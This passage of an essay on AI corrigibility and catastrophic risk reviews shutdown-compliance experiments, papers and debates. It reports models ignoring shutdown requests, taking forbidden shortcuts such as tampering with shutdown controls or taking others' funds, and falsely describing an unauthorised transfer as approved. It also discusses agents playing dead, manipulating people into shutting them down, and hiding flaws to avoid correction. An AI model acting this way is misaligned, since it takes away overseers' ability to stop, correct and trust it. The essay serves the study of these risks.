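A larger test of newer models found much less disobedience. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), inserted a shutdown request partway through records of agents at work and asked a model how it would continue. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points, for a total of 63,000 evaluations. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

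Models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded conversations with real developers, the rate was 1.4%. The team also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which it hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files the models read while working. The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2.

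| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

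Many failures without the check may have been reasonable caution, since an agent that stops for anyone would be easy to sabotage. Fable 5, for example, ignored 23% of genuine requests when it couldn't verify them and none when it could. But suspicion doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of the noncompliant responses in the developer conversations came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning as a reason to work faster, although the message told it to stop.

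These rates measure disobedience, which is broader than active resistance. In 77% of the failures in tests without a signature check, the model continued the task without mentioning the request. Such a model is already a non-resisting agent, unless it continues in order to avoid shutdown, but it is far too weak to cause a catastrophe.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. Some shortcuts meant interfering with shutdown controls, and others meant taking money or computing time that belonged to someone else. Each model attempted eight versions of every task, three times each. The models took shortcuts in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts.

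Models took forbidden shortcuts in 4 of 210 runs when the approved method worked, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers had blocked that method. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted, models used it less often if it didn't help with the task. This is modest evidence for the mechanism behind instrumental convergence, since models were more likely to take a forbidden shortcut when it was useful. The researchers found no sign of coherent planning against people, but some models misreported what they had done. One described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department.

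#### Whether resistance grows with capability

According to Thorstad, the three models that resisted shutdown most in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment were also the most capable. If that pattern had continued, it would suggest that agents capable of causing a catastrophe would also resist shutdown, but the results from 2026 don't show it continuing. When models could verify a request, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 disobeyed far less often than Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model. Developers may have trained the stronger models more carefully, but that would still show that training can reduce disobedience as capability grows.

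None of these tests can rule out that an agent is obeying only while it waits for a better chance to resist. Biyani and colleagues reduced one part of this problem by using real conversations, which outside judges found harder to recognise as tests. But an agent waiting for more power would also obey in real work until it had enough, so disguising the test wouldn't expose it. The tests also used ordinary tasks in which the model lost very little by being shut down, whereas an agent with a large, long-term goal would lose much more.

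### Whether non-resistance carries over to new settings

An agent that sincerely does not resist shutdown in tests might still resist it when circumstances change. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies when an agent that shuts down in one setting will also shut down in a similar one.

The first result covers agents that pursue a known goal almost optimally. Suppose that, in the original setting, every strategy that scores within *ε* of the best possible score shuts down within *N* steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar setting, every strategy that scores within *ε*/2 of the best and doesn't "play dead" shuts down within *N* + 1 steps on average. Two settings are similar if actions have similar effects and earn similar rewards in both.

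An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but can leave it. For example, the solvent company might add a standby mode that is just like shutdown, except that the agent can wake itself up. An agent that always shut down in trials without this mode might now go into standby instead and later resume work. Gunter and colleagues show that even an arbitrarily small change of this kind can produce an agent that never shuts down.

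Their second result covers systems, such as language models, whose outputs can change only by a limited amount when their inputs change slightly. As such a system's situation moves away from the one developers tested, the probability that it shuts down can fall only at a limited rate. Developers can therefore calculate how much safety they might lose, as long as they keep the agent's working conditions close to its test conditions.

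Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of safety allows an agent to resist shutdown temporarily, or to influence people's decision to stop it, as long as it shuts down later. Shutting down later could be too late if, for example, a microbe will escape from a solvent plant in 36 hours. The first result also holds only if people know the agent's goal, so it doesn't cover an agent that learned a different goal from the one they trained it to pursue.

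Both results concern small changes, and the change that matters most here could be very large. If the production agent has stopped on command in a thousand trials at one factory, its directors have good reason to expect it to stop at a second factory that works the same way. They have much less reason to expect this when the agent runs plants across a continent, uses processes invented since the trials, and has far more to lose by stopping. They could make each change smaller by adding one plant at a time and testing the stop command at each stage, but this works only if an agent that has begun to resist shows it while people can still stop it.

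## The case that a working off switch makes catastrophe unlikely

Engineers have made many dangerous machines safer by building one, watching it fail, stopping it, finding the cause and building a better one. The positive case for the off switch is that people can do the same with an agent that never resists shutdown. Directors who add one plant at a time and test the stop command at each stage are using this method.

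The production agent's first failures would probably be small, because few companies would let a new agent run all their plants at once. Suppose it starts with one plant, and waste from the plant kills the fish in a stream. The directors stop the agent, find the broken sensor, and add keeping the water clean to the agent's instruction. The next version runs two plants and fails differently, so they stop and repair it too. By the time an agent runs plants across a continent, people have removed the faults that appeared on a smaller scale. An agent that resisted shutdown could end this process by keeping people from stopping or rewriting it.

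Besides the off switch, the method requires people to survive each failure, notice it, find its real cause, and fix it in a way that still works when the next agent is more capable.

### The 2018 exchange about a misaligned messiah

Ryan Carey defended a version of this argument in a 2018 online exchange about a superintelligence that is corrigible but misaligned. Another researcher had compared such an AI to a messiah who sincerely tries to help his followers but leads them into a life of bliss before they have thought about what else matters. Carey replied that a corrigible messiah might poison a few followers but would stop when people found out and told him to, whereas an incorrigible one might carry on. People could then switch the corrigible AI off or give it a different objective.

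Carey also considered a messiah that secretly poisons everyone at once, leaving nobody to correct it. He thought this much less likely, because an AI that believed it was helping would have no reason to conceal what it was doing. People might still fail to understand what a vastly more intelligent AI was doing, but he doubted that anyone could be confident that such an AI would arrive soon. He was most hopeful about a corrigible AI that was only slightly more capable than people and explained its plans informatively.

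The other researcher accepted almost all of this, and thought that a corrigible but misaligned superintelligence would probably not wipe people out. But both agreed that the outcome could still be catastrophic even if the AI never turned against its operators or killed everyone. People with a very powerful and obedient tool might use it to settle into a future far worse than the one they could have had. If they could never escape it, that would be an existential catastrophe by the definition used here. Carey thought corrigibility makes the outcome depend more on people's wisdom than on the AI's, and considered this a substantial improvement.

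The exchange therefore supports the claim that extinction is unlikely more strongly than the claim that catastrophe is unlikely. It was also about a corrigible AI. The production agent would let people stop it from poisoning anyone, but it wouldn't tell them that it had started, so its operators would have to find out about the first few victims on their own.

### How learning changes the odds

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on what people learn from each failure. All the numbers here are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose each deployment of an agent has a 0.001 chance of harm that passes the point of no return before people halt it. If the deployments are independent and people learn nothing, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 deployments is:

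*1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%*

If each deployment instead halves the chance for the next one, the total is approximately:

*0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + … = 0.002*

The total then stays near 0.2%, however many deployments follow. Other rates of learning give results between these two.

| What happens to the chance of catastrophe | Total over 1,000 deployments |
|---|---|
| It stays at 0.001 | 63% |
| It halves with each deployment, but returns to 0.001 with a new model every tenth deployment | 18% |
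| It falls by 1% with each deployment | 9.5% |
| It halves with each deployment | 0.2% |

Even slow learning greatly reduces the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe falls by the same proportion with each deployment, the total chance exceeds 50% only if the thousandth deployment is still almost half as dangerous as the first. People who trust the off switch can reasonably doubt that a thousand attempts would bring so little progress.

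However, learning can't reduce the danger of the first deployment. If that deployment has a 31% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance across all deployments passes 50%, even if the chance halves with each later deployment. The danger may also grow as agents become more capable. Suppose developers introduce a new model every ten deployments, and each model starts out twice as dangerous as the last one did. Even if people halve the danger with each deployment of the same model, the total chance passes 50% with the ninth model.

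The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much people learn and how large the first serious failure would be. Both remain uncertain even with a working off switch, and people may fix only the fault they noticed. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet soon after the company closed the old one.

### An AI whose only goal is to shut down

If Thorstad is right that agents that care about people's wishes would mostly stop when asked, repeated correction could work without any special design. Goldstein and Robinson propose a design that doesn't rely on the AI caring about people's wishes. Its only final goal is to shut down, so they expect its failures to end with the AI switched off.

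An AI whose goal is to shut down would do no work if it could shut down immediately, so its developers block it from doing so until it has finished its task. Developers who worry about hacking, for example, could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code. An AI that can't break the code has to work for access to the safe. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, whereas an AI with another goal might use the same skill against people. The goal works as a tripwire because the AI disables itself when it gains the ability its developers feared, and the shutdown alerts them that it has gained that ability.

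Goldstein and Robinson also expect this AI to avoid the endless double-checking that can make even a modest goal dangerous, such as filling a cauldron in Soares's example. An AI that has shut down can't do anything more, and while it is still thinking, it can be certain that it hasn't yet succeeded.

This AI would not resist shutdown, but it would not necessarily be corrigible. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might resist people's attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They still expect it to be safe, so their proposal challenges the idea that an incorrigible agent is likely to cause a catastrophe even if it lets people stop it.

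#### Misbehaving in order to be stopped

Soares and colleagues had warned that an AI that wanted to be shut down would manipulate people into doing it. With this goal, the production agent might threaten to poison the river unless the directors pressed the button, or it might start poisoning the river.

Goldstein and Robinson answer that people could learn from such behaviour and change the AI's surroundings. They imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures so that someone will turn it off. Its developers turn it off, then make misbehaviour less rewarding for the next version. One method is a "slow shutdown", in which they reduce the AI's computing power until it can barely act. Suppose honest work would lead to shutdown in ten days and disturbing pictures in one. If the pictures instead led to thirty days at very low power, honest work would be the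 faster way to shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson think manipulation would be a decisive objection only if someone showed that no arrangement of obstacles could work. They leave open that this might be true for a superintelligence. Their answer is convincing for disturbing pictures, which do no lasting harm, but less so for an AI that can do something irreversible to get its way. They themselves mention that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself and a large part of the population. If its developers survived, they could improve the next version, but they couldn't undo the explosion.

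Training might also produce a goal slightly different from the intended one. An AI that learned to value pressing the button, rather than the shutdown that follows, would have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. An AI that regarded all its copies as part of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure every copy had stopped. Goldstein and Robinson say their proposal does little to guard against an AI that pretends to have the right goal until people release it.

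Companies may also dislike a product that keeps trying to switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, then giving more ordinary goals to the AIs that companies release. This would let people make their early mistakes with a safer kind of AI, but the released versions would lack the tripwire.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for expecting people to have time to correct their mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Inventing a method can be quick, but turning it into a useful product takes longer, and organisations then have to change how they work. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hadn't shown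 up in the productivity statistics, because factories had to redesign their layouts to benefit from it.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most damage. A program learning a board game can improve within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice and correction, but this has taken more than two decades because developers can't safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road. If factories adopt production agents at a similar pace, people will have many chances to correct the agents after small failures before any agent runs plants across a continent.

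One of their examples is a tool from the healthcare software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. People found the fault by using the tool, which fits the argument from repeated correction, but the example also shows that a system can pass its tests and fail in practice.

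Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. A resilient society can recover from more failures, so it reaches the point of no return later, if at all. They describe how regulators responded to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The new rules included "circuit breakers", which pause trading automatically, before anyone has explained a fall in prices. These rules didn't prevent Knight Capital's losses two years later, but the market survived both failures.

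In his World Bank slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, Narayanan sums up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". The essay is fairly careful about how far this optimism extends, since Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't estimate probabilities. They reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea. Their argument is therefore mostly a reason to doubt that anyone will soon face an agent like the production agent at its most capable, and is much less informative about what would happen if someone did.

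They also expect AI's risks to come mainly from its deployment, not its development. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not have prevented the attack. Slow adoption also gives people longer to become dependent on a system they may later need to stop.

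The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that strict speed limits hold back AI progress. It also rejects the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning its goals. An off switch on a misaligned agent is an example of such control.

### A failure that ends the learning

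Yudkowsky and Soares reply that repeated correction doesn't work for the failure that matters most. Developers can learn from the mistakes of an AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the first time they run one that could, a mistake may leave nobody alive to learn from it. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant describes this as a gap between failures that people can observe and failure that "kills the observer". Gradual progress doesn't remove the gap, because lessons from the weaker systems must still hold for the stronger one.

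Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, makes the same point in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He says that engineers could redesign an early aeroplane after it crashed, but nobody could redesign an AI after it had killed everyone.

Others reply that developers can learn a lot before that point. Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to provide a lot of feedback. The researcher Sam Marks suggests that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers chances to study deception. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, his defenders answer that he never denied this, but doubts that people will learn enough.

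If this is the disagreement, anyone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain needs an argument about how quickly people learn. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but argues that Yudkowsky's case for putting the probability above 98% doesn't withstand scrutiny. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also considers the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven, partly because the book leaves open what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

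#### How the off switch changes the first critical attempt

Another participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post calls an attempt critical if making it is likely to prevent further attempts. Launching a superintelligence would be critical because it could probably stop people from launching another. This reason is weaker for an agent that does not resist shutdown. Even if the production agent were capable of killing everyone, people could halt it partway through a harmful plan and start again. Its launch would be critical only if its ordinary work might make catastrophe unavoidable before they halted it. The off switch therefore makes some otherwise fatal failures survivable, and how many depends on how quickly people can halt the agent.

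A third participant compares the problem to steering, where people fail if a system drifts off course faster than they can correct it. Engineers lost a Viking spacecraft as soon as they lost their only way of sending it corrections. They lost Mars Observer after vapour had built up for 11 months without any sensor detecting it. The production agent always accepts corrections, and being able to receive them would have saved Viking. But the agent also leaves its waste-pipe sensor broken, so its directors could lose control of events as Mars Observer's engineers did.

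People may also know about a fault and not repair it. According to one account in the same discussion, at least two people had worked out how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode in the circumstances in which it later did. A technical fix seemed too expensive for such a risk, so the manuals told operators to avoid those circumstances, but the control system didn't display a figure they needed to do so. Engineers made the fix only after the explosion in 1986, and they had that chance because the disaster was survivable.

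#### Faults that testing doesn't reveal

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, by the researcher Jeremy Gillen, argues that learning from visible failures soon reaches a limit. Gillen imagines people testing their first cargo ship on a lake. They quickly find and repair the leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. No test on the lake will reveal the remaining weaknesses, so they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

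He thinks AI developers are in a worse position than the shipbuilders. When developers see bad behaviour, they can add examples of it to the training data and train the AI not to repeat it. The behaviour disappears, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the AI to pass that test. An AI that has spent years improving itself and thinking about its own aims may behave in ways that no test revealed.

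This changes the earlier arithmetic. Suppose nine-tenths of the initial 0.001 chance comes from faults that people can see, and that part halves with every deployment. The other tenth comes from hidden faults and never falls. The total chance over 1,000 deployments is then about 10%, nearly all of it from the hidden faults. This is well below the earlier figure of 63%, but still about fifty times the earlier figure of 0.2%.

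Gillen concludes that this way of developing AI is almost certain to fail. He bases this on a list of faults that could survive testing, and he acknowledges that searching for such faults may turn up many implausible ones and exaggerate the danger. He also considers the loss of corrigibility, including the willingness to accept correction. If a production agent reliably stayed willing to stop, people could respond to a hidden fault once it appeared, as long as the agent hadn't already done irreversible harm.

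### Whether a partly corrigible agent repairs itself

People would have fewer faults to find themselves if the agent helped to correct them. Christiano expects an agent that is already somewhat corrigible to do this. In a passage that Gillen quotes, he observes that an agent with only a rough idea of what its overseers want can still work out that they would like that idea to be more accurate, and so would help them improve it. Developers would then only have to get close enough to corrigibility at the start, which Christiano compares to releasing a ball anywhere on the slope of a basin and letting it roll to the bottom.

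On this view, corrigibility can arise without separate training. An agent that does what its overseers would currently prefer will accept correction because they would prefer it to.

Harms disagrees with this last step. Suppose an agent has learned to put too much weight on happiness when it judges what people want. If it reveals the mistake, its overseers may correct it, and people will then be less happy, which the agent considers worse. So it has a reason to say nothing. Harms's overview *0. CAST* proposes training an agent to have corrigibility as its only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to avoid correction. Harms also expects an almost corrigible agent to help people make it more corrigible. Both researchers accept the idea of the basin, but they disagree about which agents start inside it.

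Harms thinks willingness to shut down is the wrong goal on its own. He imagines "Sleepy-Bot", an AI that wants only to deactivate itself. It might be harmless however intelligent it was, but it would probably be useless, and training that narrowly missed this goal could produce a dangerous agent. Goldstein and Robinson's obstacles are meant to make such an AI useful, but they don't make it want to help people correct it. Harms wants an agent that reports its flaws, prefers actions that people can easily reverse, and checks that they understand the consequences of their orders.

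Harms has since become less confident in his proposal. A year after publishing it, he reported that his formula for rewarding corrigibility would have given an agent a reason to ruin the world, and that none of the researchers who read it seemed to have noticed. He also now thinks the picture of a basin is misleading, because two agents may behave almost identically even if turning one into the other would require a complete redesign. An agent that is nearly corrigible may therefore have no easy route to full corrigibility. He still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values. According to 80,000 Hours, there was essentially no experimental work on making corrigibility an agent's only goal as of October 2025.

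The production agent starts outside the basin on both accounts, because it isn't trying to do what the directors would prefer and doesn't value being correctable. Its indifference to shutdown gives it no reason to learn more about what they want or to tell them where its understanding is wrong. How quickly the danger falls from one deployment to the next therefore depends on how well people find faults that the agent doesn't mention.
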